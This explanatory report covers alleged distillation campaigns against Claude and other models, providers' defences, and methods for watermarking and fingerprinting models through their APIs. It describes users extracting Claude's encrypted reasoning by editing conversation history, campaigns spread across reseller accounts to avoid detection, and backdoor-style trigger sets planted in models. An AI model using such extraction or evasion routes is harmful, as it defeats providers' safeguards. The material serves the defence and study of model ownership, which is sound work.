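OpenAI and Google have made similar reports. On September 30, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked the activity to more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, but CNAS notes that Google didn't name those responsible.

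IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a later accusation by Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

It is hard to say how much the copying helps. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Claude is currently a useful teacher for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks using software tools, but will be less special once other models catch up. The article roughly guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put the 16 million exchanges reported in February at 160 to 400 billion tokens. NightVision needs about as many tokens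 to estimate a few facts about a model's architecture.

### What the provider sees

Anthropic had evidence that no outside verifier has. It says it identified the three developers from internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

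Much of this can be detected only by looking at many requests together. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. The developers also tried to disguise their activity by buying access through resellers. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

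An outside verifier can compare only the models' answers. IBTimes UK points out that similar answers don't prove distillation. The two models may have learned from the same public text. This leaves open whether a distilled model carries more specific traces of its teacher.

One of Anthropic's allegations resembles the case Zhao and colleagues described, in which a provider passes off another company's model as its own. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If so, someone testing Kimi during those days could have mistaken Claude's answers for proof that Kimi was a copy. Anthropic could tell forwarding from copying because it had received the requests.

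The provider also has incomplete evidence, because its logs record who requested answers but not what happened to them afterwards. If a developer buys records from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, the logs may show only the reseller's ordinary customers.

Outsiders also have to trust the provider's reading of its own logs. IBTimes UK noted in October that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data showing that the campaigns took place. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with the companies it accuses and used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But its allegations are specific, and the reports from OpenAI and Google make it more plausible that such campaigns are common.

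### Restricting access to reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering. Anthropic considers transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The reasoning gives a student model every step to imitate, while a final answer may be a single number. Claude's API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and customers send it back with their next message so that the model can continue from it.

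Some users found ways to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed. This rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. On some models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Developers who edit conversations for good reasons, such as shortening long ones, may have to change their software.

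On October 12, Anthropic reported that its new defences had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, which The Straits Times also gives as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and added a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It said the classifier wrongly blocked less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that on some days the remaining extraction was too small to measure.

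The reduction is impressive, but it covers only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own platform, as counted by Anthropic, and presumably leaves out any extraction the company failed to detect. Any customer can still get ordinary answers, which remain useful for training. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic also admitted it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

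Some of the copying may have moved to other companies' models. The Information reported, according to IBTimes UK, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences they considered looser. The report relied on anonymous sources, and none of the three companies had confirmed it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Reuters was reporting by late November that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out. If these reports are right, total distillation has fallen by less than Anthropic's figure suggests.

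Hiding the reasoning could also affect a company's legal position. The accusations mostly concern breaches of terms of service, but a company might also claim that a rival stole its trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks this claim is weak for ordinary answers, because the law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get the answers. It says the case would be different for full hidden reasoning or complete token probabilities. Anthropic now alleges that several developers extracted hidden reasoning, so it may have a stronger claim over the reasoning than over the answers.

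## How can an owner put a mark in a model and read it through an API?

An owner can train a model to give preset wrong answers to a chosen set of inputs, called a trigger set, then count how many of those answers a suspect's API returns. Adi and colleagues adapted this from the backdoor attack, in which someone who controls a model's training teaches it to misbehave on chosen inputs. The method works because a large neural network has enough spare parameters to memorise a hundred arbitrary answers and still perform its main task.

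### A trigger set and its keys

Their scheme for image classifiers has three procedures, KeyGen, Mark and Verify.

KeyGen produces a secret marking key and a public verification key. The marking key consists of 100 abstract pictures, each with a label that the owner draws at random from the classifier's list of classes, so one might be labelled "automobile". The verification key is a set of cryptographic commitments, one for each picture and each label. Nobody can read a committed picture or label without the owner's help, and the owner can't change it after making the commitment. Publishing the commitments with a time stamp proves that the owner chose the pictures and labels before that date.

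In the Mark step, the owner puts the trigger set into the model by training the classifier as usual but adding two trigger pictures to every batch of training pictures. The owner can do this from the start of training or add the mark to a finished model.

To run Verify, a judge takes both keys and checks that the preset labels are wrong, that the trigger pictures and their labels match the commitments, and that the suspect model gives the preset label for all but a small share of the triggers. Only the last check involves the suspect model, and the model's API needs to return only a label.

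Adi and colleagues wanted the scheme to have four properties:

- Functionality preservation: the marked model is as accurate as an unmarked one.
- Unremovability: a thief who knows the method and the public key can't remove the mark and keep the model's accuracy, at least not much faster than by training a new model.
- Unforgeability: someone who has only the public key can't convince a judge that the model is theirs.
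- Non-trivial ownership: nobody can prepare a key in advance that will match models they have never seen.

They proved that the scheme has these properties if the commitments are secure and the backdoor is hard to remove. But an owner mostly wants to know whether the backdoor is hard to remove, which only experiments can show.

The judge also has to keep the marking key secret, because anyone who learns it can retrain the model so that the triggers no longer work. An owner could embed several trigger sets and reveal a different one in each dispute, but a model can hold only a limited number. Adi and colleagues sketched a way to prove ownership repeatedly without revealing the remaining triggers, but left an efficient version as an open problem.

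### What the experiments found

Adi and colleagues tested the scheme on three standard collections of pictures. These are the results for models that they marked from the start of training:

| Collection | Classes | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Matches in 100 triggers, unmarked | Matches, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.4% | 93.8% | 7 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 1 | 100 |
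| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.6% | 66.5% | 0 | 100 |

The mark made almost no difference to accuracy. To test whether it would last, the researchers fine-tuned the CIFAR models, or trained them further, with as much data and for as many rounds as in the original training. Models marked from the start kept nearly all their trigger answers, but models marked after training were more fragile and lost many of theirs when the fine-tuning replaced the last layer and retrained all the others. The researchers also simulated a thief adding a second trigger set to a marked model. After fine-tuning, the thief's mark had faded much more than the owner's.

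The mark partly survived even when Adi and colleagues retrained the models for a different task. Models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still matched 72 and 62 triggers, respectively, after retraining on another dataset, and an ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 matched 24. But to read these marks, the researchers put the original output layer back on the retrained model. An owner who has only an API can't do that, so the mark could remain in the stolen weights without the owner being able to read it.

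### How many matches are enough?

Suppose an owner sends 100 triggers to a suspect classifier with 10 classes, and 40 of the answers match the preset labels. An innocent model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each random label, so the expected number of matches is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from 10, is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$$

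Forty matches is therefore 10 standard deviations above the expected number, and the exact probability of an innocent model getting 40 or more is about 3 in 10¹⁵. This means the mark is still very strong evidence after a thief has destroyed more than half of it. Even if the owner had tested a million innocent models, the chance that any would score this high would be about 3 in a billion.

This calculation assumes that the owner chose the triggers and labels at random, without regard to the suspect model. The random labels matter most, because an innocent model that calls every abstract picture an automobile will still match only about 10 of the 100 labels. If the owner had labelled all 100 pictures "automobile", the same model would match every one. An accuser who chooses the triggers after studying the suspect model can get almost any score, which is why the time-stamped commitments matter.

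### Marks that survive copying through an API

A model that a customer trains on the original model's answers may not learn the trigger set's answers, because the customer has no reason to query the original with abstract pictures.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a model that takes two numbers, normally between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, its owner has also taught it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which is the trigger. A customer who asks only about numbers between 0 and 1 can train a copy that learns the addition rule almost perfectly but answers "no" to the trigger. Copies of larger networks lose the watermark in the same way, where ordinary pictures and triggers tend to activate different neurons.

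Jia and colleagues changed the training so that the same neurons would handle both the triggers and ordinary pictures. Their triggers are pictures of one class with a small pattern added, labelled as another class, the target. An extra term in the training objective rewards the model for representing the triggers and ordinary pictures of the target class in similar ways. The customer would then find it hard to learn to recognise the target class without also learning some of the response to the triggers.

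In six tests on pictures and speech, the copies gave the preset answer to an average of 38% of entangled triggers and 6% of ordinary ones, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. The mark lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 3 at most. Fewer than 100 queries were enough to identify a copy with 95% confidence, but a test at that standard would still misidentify one in 20 unrelated models as copies. An owner who wanted stronger proof would need more queries.

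Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, used a similar idea to protect models from thieves who have the weights. They made each trigger by combining two ordinary training pictures, for example by joining them into one larger picture, and labelled it as a third class. During training they also masked random weights to spread the mark through the network. They report that the owner could verify the mark every time, even after aggressive fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights).

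An owner can also mark the API's answers instead of the original model. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) has the API return a wrong label for a tiny share of queries. The API combines each input with a secret key to produce a number that looks random, and changes the answer if that number is below a cutoff. The same input always gets the same answer, so asking twice doesn't expose the change. A customer who trains a model on these answers will probably teach it the errors too, and the owner can use them as a trigger set. Since customers send different inputs, the owner can also use the errors to tell whose queries were used to train the copy.

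A classifier with more classes needs fewer errors, because a chance match is less likely. Szyller and colleagues wanted to recognize a copy that repeated only half the errors, and to keep the chance of a false match below 1 in 2⁶⁴ even if a judge checked the marks of a million customers. They needed 109 errors for a classifier with 10 classes but only 27 for one with 256. These errors made up 0.03% to 0.43% of the answers that a thief would need. They then ran two published copying attacks on six models, and the copies repeated 71% to 100% of the errors.

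These marks have two weaknesses. Fine-tuning can remove them without hurting the copy's accuracy if the thief has plenty of other data, and so can training a second copy on the first copy's answers. Szyller and colleagues argue that most thieves don't have that much data, because those who did would have less need to copy a model. A thief can also split the queries among many accounts, so that each receives only a small part of the mark. For one classifier, Szyller and colleagues calculated that the API could withstand 35 cooperating accounts with errors in under 1% of its answers. The copying campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts. An owner who linked those accounts could perhaps combine the errors they received into one trigger set.

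Honest customers also get the wrong answers. For this reason, *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), which applied the method to an early language model, changed only 0.1% of answers. An occasional wrong label may be acceptable in a photo app but would be hard to justify in a medical service.

Zhao and colleagues avoid deliberate errors by placing a separate checking program beside the model in the API. If a query contains a code that only someone with the owner's key could produce, the program adds proof of ownership to the answer. All other queries go through the model as usual, so its accuracy doesn't change. This method can expose a reseller who passes queries on to the owner's API, but it doesn't help if someone steals the weights, because the mark isn't in them.

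### Why robust marks can cost accuracy

*Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* gives a mathematical reason why a mark in a classifier's labels is often either fragile or costly. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the label that the model returns, $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the correct label, $Y_w$ the label that the mark requires and $C$ the number of classes. Then

$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \le \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{\text{sem}})$$

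The left side is the amount of information about the mark that the answer can carry, given the correct label. The right side is the most information any label can carry, minus the part the model already uses to answer correctly. With 10 equally common classes, a label carries at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A model that is always right uses all 3.32 bits and leaves none for a mark. A model that is right 94.6% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, leaves at most about 0.47 bits per answer.

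Abstract pictures avoid this limit because they have no correct label. But the same paper proves that a model can be as good as possible at its main task while keeping no information about such triggers, so a thief may be able to erase them without making the model worse at that task. Triggers that resemble ordinary pictures are harder to erase, but the model has to mislabel them.

The limit doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy, since a few hundred wrong answers would hardly affect a model's overall score. Presumably the bigger loss comes from the model applying what it learns from the triggers to similar pictures. In one experiment, the researchers rotated 250 pictures from a single CIFAR-10 class and gave them all the same wrong label. The model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%, more than if it had got every picture in that class wrong. With random labels, accuracy fell by only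 2.3 points, but fine-tuning then cut the share of triggers that matched their assigned labels from 92% to 16%, not far above chance.

TOPMark reads the mark from the probabilities of the top few classes (the top-k outputs) instead of the label alone. It sets aside the model's main prediction and uses a secret key to split the other classes into two groups. During training, the model learns to give one group or the other a higher average probability on each trigger. The main prediction can stay correct, and an unmarked model matches about half the triggers by chance.

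A comparison of TOPMark with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 used 20 marked and 20 unmarked models for each method. The last two columns give the share of marked models that the test detected at a 5% false positive rate.

| Mark | Accuracy | Caught after fine-tuning | Caught after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | — | — |
| Unrelated pictures | 94.1% | 20% | 20% |
| Pictures with added logos | 94.2% | 5% | 10% |
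| Entangled triggers | 91.5% | 60% | 80% |
| MEA-Defender, a 2024 scheme against copying | 76.9% | 100% | 100% |
| TOPMark | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |

Across the image tests, TOPMark detected an average of 99.5% of marked models and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points. The verifier could see the probability of every class in these tests. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 and a set of news articles, the top three probabilities were nearly enough for detection. Many classification APIs return that much, but TOPMark does not work with those that return only a label.

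The unrelated pictures did much worse here than in Adi and colleagues' own experiments. One possible reason is that Adi and colleagues fine-tuned with the very small training steps they had used at the end of the original training, which may have changed the models little. Entangled triggers lowered accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 14 on a collection of larger pictures, more than Jia and colleagues had found. So an owner shouldn't assume that a mark will survive just because it survived its inventors' tests.

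### Secret questions for language models

A language model's answer is much longer than a label, so it has more room for a mark. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the owner trains the model to answer a secret prompt with a preset text, and the verifier checks whether a suspect model's answer begins with that text. If the preset text is four tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing it. One match could then be stronger evidence than the 40 matches in the earlier example.

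The verifier needs only text from the API, but the mark has to survive whatever the thief does to the model. Retraining a large language model from scratch to add a mark is very expensive, so owners usually add one to a finished model. Marks added this way were more fragile in Adi and colleagues' tests. *From Bits to Beliefs* argues that proof of ownership shouldn't depend on a few secret question-answer pairs surviving. A strange prompt or answer is also easier for a host to notice and block.

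*ForgetMark* (2026) instead trains the model to stop giving answers that it was almost certain to give before. The owner picks 100 prompts that had such answers. If the suspect model's API returns probabilities, the verifier checks that the expected answer to each prompt has a probability below 0.1%. If the API returns only text, the verifier checks that the model's answer shares almost no wording with the expected one. Because the evidence is a missing answer, the owner also needs to show that unrelated models usually give it.

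*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides the mark in correct answers to questions that have many of them, such as a request for five random whole numbers between 0 and 101. There are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 ways to choose five different numbers in order, or about 9 billion, so the choice can encode 33 bits. An owner could put a different code in each customer's copy and use it to find out who leaked the model.

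Li and colleagues make the model give the chosen numbers by using model editing, which changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. Their software calculates a small change to some of the weights that produces the new answers while preserving a sample of the model's other knowledge. Adding a 32-bit mark took less than 20 seconds, compared with almost two hours for fine-tuning. They could then read every mark correctly. The verifier needs only the model's text output and doesn't have to control the sampling settings.

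Speed doesn't make the mark durable, though. Li and colleagues claim only "a certain degree of robustness" against common attacks. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists fine-tuning, later edits, merging with other models and distillation among the threats to such marks. Lu and colleagues object that these marks depend on rigid question templates.

### Marks in ordinary answers and reasoning

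Some recent schemes spread the mark over many ordinary answers instead. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), the owner fine-tunes a model so that its conclusions on a chosen subject follow private patterns of meaning, whatever the exact wording. The verifier asks new questions on that subject and tests whether the patterns appear often enough across the answers. The test needs only the text of the answers, and the paper reports that the mark remained detectable after fine-tuning, pruning and distillation. The mark plausibly survives distillation because a customer who copies the model by asking ordinary questions about that subject will collect marked answers.

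Lu and colleagues put the mark in the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Some tokens in the reasoning affect the answer much more than others, and in school maths problems these influential tokens are mostly digits. Training pushes the model's hidden state towards a secret direction $v$ at the influential tokens and keeps it at right angles to $v$ at most others. Moving the hidden state along $v$ changes the logits in proportion to $Wv$, where $W$ is the model's last matrix. The verifier looks for this pattern in the log-probabilities. Fine-tuning also changes the log-probabilities, so the verifier estimates the general shift from a set of especially sensitive tokens and subtracts it.

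In tests on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method had a 100% success rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After the researchers fine-tuned all of one model's parameters, the success rate was 99.6% when they trained it on general instructions and 100% when they trained it on maths problems. Storing the parameters less precisely reduced the success rate to 94.6%. The mark lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 73.2% to 72.4%. Scores on 14 other tests rose or fell by up to 6 points.

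The same study tested two versions of an earlier question-answer mark, and both had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on all four models, even before any attack. This uniform result suggests that the test procedure never triggered those marks, so it is poor evidence that the new method is better.

The new method also needs much more from the API than a secret question does. It needs visible reasoning and more log-probabilities than the commercial APIs in Lu and colleagues' survey return. They argue that a host who turned off log-probabilities would lose customers whose software relies on them. That may deter some hosts, but one hiding a stolen model could well accept the loss. Hiding the reasoning, as Anthropic does with Claude's, would also defeat the test.

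## How well can a model be identified from its answers, without gradients or parameters?

An owner who released a model without a watermark can still test a suspect model for a fingerprint, a pattern in the answers that is distinctive to the owner's model. The MiniCPM team had an unusually good fingerprint in the way its model read ancient bamboo script, but most owners have to rely on subtler patterns, such as wording or repeated mistakes. Tests of these patterns are more accurate than guessing, but so far much less accurate than tests that use the suspect model's parameters.

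### Common questions and tailored ones

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box fingerprints into untargeted and targeted types. In an untargeted test, the verifier puts the same questions to the original model and the suspect model and compares their answers. LLMmap, for example, sends eight fixed questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a library of known models.

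Model Equality Testing, which raised many false alarms when Wang and colleagues added system prompts, is also untargeted. The verifier collects a set of answers from each API, measures how similar the texts are, position by position, and then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets. If the original sets differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones, the answers probably didn't come from the same model with the same settings.

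In a targeted test, the owner designs prompts that should get a particular answer only from the source model and its descendants. TRAP searches for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the source model give a preset answer, such as "314" when asked for a random number. An unrelated model should be no more likely to answer 314 with the string than without it.

TRAP's search needs the source model's gradients, so only the suspect model can be treated as a black box. A journalist or regulator who can reach both models only through their APIs can't use TRAP.

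*AdaptPrint* is harder to classify because it generates continuation and follow-up questions from the suspect service's earlier answers instead of using a fixed list.

### Why might a gradient carry more information than an answer?

Tests that compare parameters directly can be almost perfect, so a black-box tester wants to observe whatever preserves the most information about the parameters. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that the best candidate is a gradient, in this case how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. Their method, ZeroPrint, first appeared in 2025.

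Their argument starts with a single artificial neuron:

$$Y = f(WX + K)$$

The neuron multiplies its input $X$ by a weight $W$, adds a constant $K$ and passes the total through a curved function $f$. In many language models, $f$ squeezes large negative totals to almost zero, so very different weights can produce nearly the same output. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is

$$D = W f'(WX + K)$$

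where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. Here $W$ also appears outside the function, so the curve may hide less of it.

To compare the two, Shao and colleagues use Fisher information, which measures how precisely someone could estimate $W$ from an observation. They prove that

$$\frac{I_D}{I_Y} \ge 4 + \frac{1}{2v}\left(\frac{a}{bW}\right)^2$$

where $I_D$ and $I_Y$ are the information that the gradient and the output carry about $W$, $a$ is the slope of $f$ at $K$, $b$ is the rate at which that slope changes, and $v$ is the variance of the input. The right side is never less than 4. With the common function SiLU, a weight of 1, a constant of 0 and a variance of 1, it is 4.5, so the gradient carries at least 4.5 times as much information about the weight as the output does.

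The proof covers one neuron with one input, whereas a language model has many neurons in successive layers. It also assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, that $b$ isn't zero, and that the slope of $f$ changes linearly, which is only approximately true near $K$.

The proof also assumes the observer doesn't know the input, which seems a more serious problem because an auditor chooses the prompts. Someone who knew $X$, $K$ and $f$ could often calculate $W$ exactly from a single output, without a gradient. Where $f$ is almost flat, its slope is close to zero, so the gradient, like the output, reveals little about the weight. The theorem is a reason to try gradients, but only experiments can show whether they identify real models better.

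### How ZeroPrint estimates a gradient from text

ZeroPrint replaces whole words in a prompt because text, unlike a picture, can't be changed by tiny amounts. It takes the first 20 words of two programming exercises and asks the model to complete the code. It then makes four variants of each prompt by replacing three words with words of similar meaning, which it finds using an older language tool called GloVe. The replacements can be rough. In one published example, "Write a function" became "Book a function".

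The verifier sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for a total of 200 queries. A separate sentence embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Averaging the lists for the 20 answers to each prompt reduces the effect of random sampling.

For each variant $j$ of prompt $i$, the verifier subtracts the original prompt's numbers from the variant's to get the input change $\Delta x_{i,j}$, and does the same with the answers to get the output change $\Delta y_{i,j}$. ZeroPrint then looks for a table of numbers, $J_i$, that predicts the output changes from the input changes. It uses ridge regression:

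$$J_i = \arg\min_J \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert \Delta y_{i,j} - J\Delta x_{i,j} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

The first term sums the squared prediction errors over the $m$ variants. The second penalises large numbers in the table, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Suppose each text were a single number, and one variant changed the input by 1 and the output by 3, while another changed the input by 2 and the output by 5. Without a penalty, the best estimate of $J$ is 13/5, or 2.6. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 13/6, or about 2.2.

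The real table has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, while four variants supply only 3,072 output numbers. Countless tables would therefore fit the data, and the penalty leads to one with small entries. ZeroPrint averages the tables for the two prompts and uses the result as the model's fingerprint. If the source's and suspect's fingerprints correlate strongly enough, the test flags the suspect as a derivative.

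The fingerprint uses so few variants that it is a very incomplete estimate of a gradient. It is closer to a record of how eight particular rewordings change the model's output.

### Results with 200 queries

Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint on LeafBench, the benchmark that accompanied the 2025 survey. LeafBench has 149 versions of seven open models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Some versions were fine-tuned, quantised or merged with other models, which changed their parameters. Others keep the original parameters but use a different system prompt, different sampling settings or document search. A good test should match each version only to its own base model.

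The comparison limited each method to 200 queries per model. It also included REEF, a white-box method that compares two models' hidden states on the same inputs.

| Method | Access | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | White-box | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| ZeroPrint | Text from both models | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | Text from the suspect, weights of the source | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text from both models | 0.661 | 32.9% |
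| LLMmap | Text from both models | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Comparison of answer embeddings | Text from both models | 0.581 | 28.2% |

ZeroPrint's AUC is only 0.008 higher than TRAP's, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either result. Its advantage is much clearer at a 1% false positive rate, but it still misses nearly two-thirds of the derivative models.

ZeroPrint does better with more queries. Its AUC rose to 0.778 with 14 variants of each prompt, or 600 queries in all, and fell to 0.607 when each prompt was sent only once. The choice of prompts also matters. The AUC was 0.720 with code and 0.622 with questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Shao and colleagues think related models complete code more consistently than they answer open questions. If they used these comparisons to choose ZeroPrint's settings, its main score is probably slightly too high, because the comparisons used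 the same benchmark as that score.

In November 2026, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, got better results with the same number of queries and no regression. They put typing errors into code prompts by swapping neighbouring letters, then recorded the direction in which each set of errors moved the average answer. Their score is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i^S - \bar r^S)\cdot(r_i^T - \bar r^T)$$

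Here $K$ is the number of altered prompts, 16 in the paper's tests. $r_i^S$ and $r_i^T$ are the directions in which altered prompt $i$ moved the source's and the suspect's answers, and the bars mark each model's average direction. Subtracting the average removes the part of a model's response that is common to all typing errors. The score is high if, after this subtraction, the same errors move both models' answers in similar directions.

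SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and a true positive rate of 40.3% at a 1% false positive rate. When Han and colleagues shuffled one model's changes, so that they were comparing reactions to different errors, the AUC fell to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. A simpler score without the subtraction still had an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.721 for ZeroPrint in their own run.

These results suggest that comparing how two models react to the same small change helps, but that ZeroPrint's gradient estimate isn't the important part. The comparison between ZeroPrint and SetPrint is slightly imperfect, because SetPrint also used a different kind of change and twice as many original prompts.

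### Reading the weights instead

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) introduces a test for a verifier who can inspect both models' weights. The test uses two matrices from the attention layers, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which control how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

Comparing these matrices number by number wouldn't be reliable, because someone can change them without changing how the model behaves. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were the single numbers 6 and 2, for example, doubling the first and halving the second would leave their product at 12. The same is true of whole matrices:

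$$(W_Q C)(W_K C^{-\top})^\top = W_Q C C^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

SELF therefore works with products of the two matrices. From each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of another, which gives a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. These numbers describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions, and they stay the same if someone reorders the model's internal dimensions. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints.

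The chat version of Llama 2 7B is 0.8 away from the original. CodeLlama, which was trained on a further 500 billion tokens, is 12.7 away. The closest unrelated model in the same test is 34.5 away.

On LeafBench, SELF had an AUC of 0.986 and a TPR of 97.9% at 1% FPR. SELF was tested on 65 model instances and ZeroPrint on 149, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The smaller set may leave out versions that differ only in their prompts or settings, which don't affect a test of the weights. But REEF scored about the same on both sets, with a TPR of 62.7% on the smaller one and 63.4% on the larger, so an easier set probably doesn't explain most of the gap between SELF and ZeroPrint.

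Even a very accurate test of weights can't identify every kind of copying. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The distance SELF measures between this model and the Qwen model is 3.4, which correctly identifies where the weights came from but doesn't show that the training answers came from R1.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) proposes a separate test for distillation. A teacher model tends to give high probabilities to its student's answers. It may do the same for easy answers, or for answers from a model with similar training data, so the test compares the suspect with other reference models. Its "black-box" access can include output probabilities or logits, which many APIs don't return.

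They also warn that fingerprints designed for text models can confuse two models that legitimately share an ancestor, such as Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, which both contain the Qwen2 language model. An owner who finds a match has to rule out that both developers started from the same open model.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 suspects

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, 10 of which are derivatives of the owner's model. Any test with a false positive rate of 1% will wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990.

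| Test | Derivatives caught | Innocent models accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | About 4 | About 10 | 27% |
| SetPrint | About 4 | About 10 | 29% |
| REEF | About 6 | About 10 | 39% |
| SELF | About 10 | About 10 | 50% |

Even if a test caught all 10 derivatives, half the models it flagged would be unrelated. An owner using SELF could try a stricter threshold, since the distances between related and unrelated models leave some room for one. But 65 model instances are too few to show how many derivatives the test would still catch at a false positive rate such as 0.01%.

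The results are very different if the owner has already narrowed the search to, say, 20 suspect models, and other evidence suggests that half of them are derivatives. ZeroPrint would catch about four of the 10 derivatives, with only about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the other 10 models. A weak fingerprint can therefore support an existing suspicion, but it is a poor way to search for copies among thousands of models.

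### Is an API serving the model it advertises?

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and secretly serve a cheap one. A customer who suspects this can often compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API, but needs a different test from an owner looking for stolen weights. An ownership test should still recognise a model after fine-tuning, while a substitution test should tolerate a new system prompt but detect a switch to a smaller model from the same family.

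Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to leading models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They used LLMmap to test 24 endpoints, each a model sold by one of three services. Eleven endpoints most closely matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

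Some of the mismatches look like fraud. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model. Others are harder to explain as fraud. One service's "GPT-4o mini" most resembled GPT-4o, and another's "GPT-5 mini" most resembled GPT-5, though a dishonest reseller would have no obvious reason to serve a more expensive model. In seven of the 11 failures, the closest match came from the same developer as the advertised model, so the test may have confused related models.

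A match can also be misleading. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence about which model is running, not as proof.

They also tested the methods on six endpoints of their own, three that served the model they claimed to and three that served a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the tests on the correct endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing had a false-positive rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7% of substitutions. If these error rates also held for the shadow APIs, most of the 11 failures would be believable. But the shadow APIs may use different hidden prompts and settings from the official ones, and later tests suggest that the error rates don't hold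 for them.

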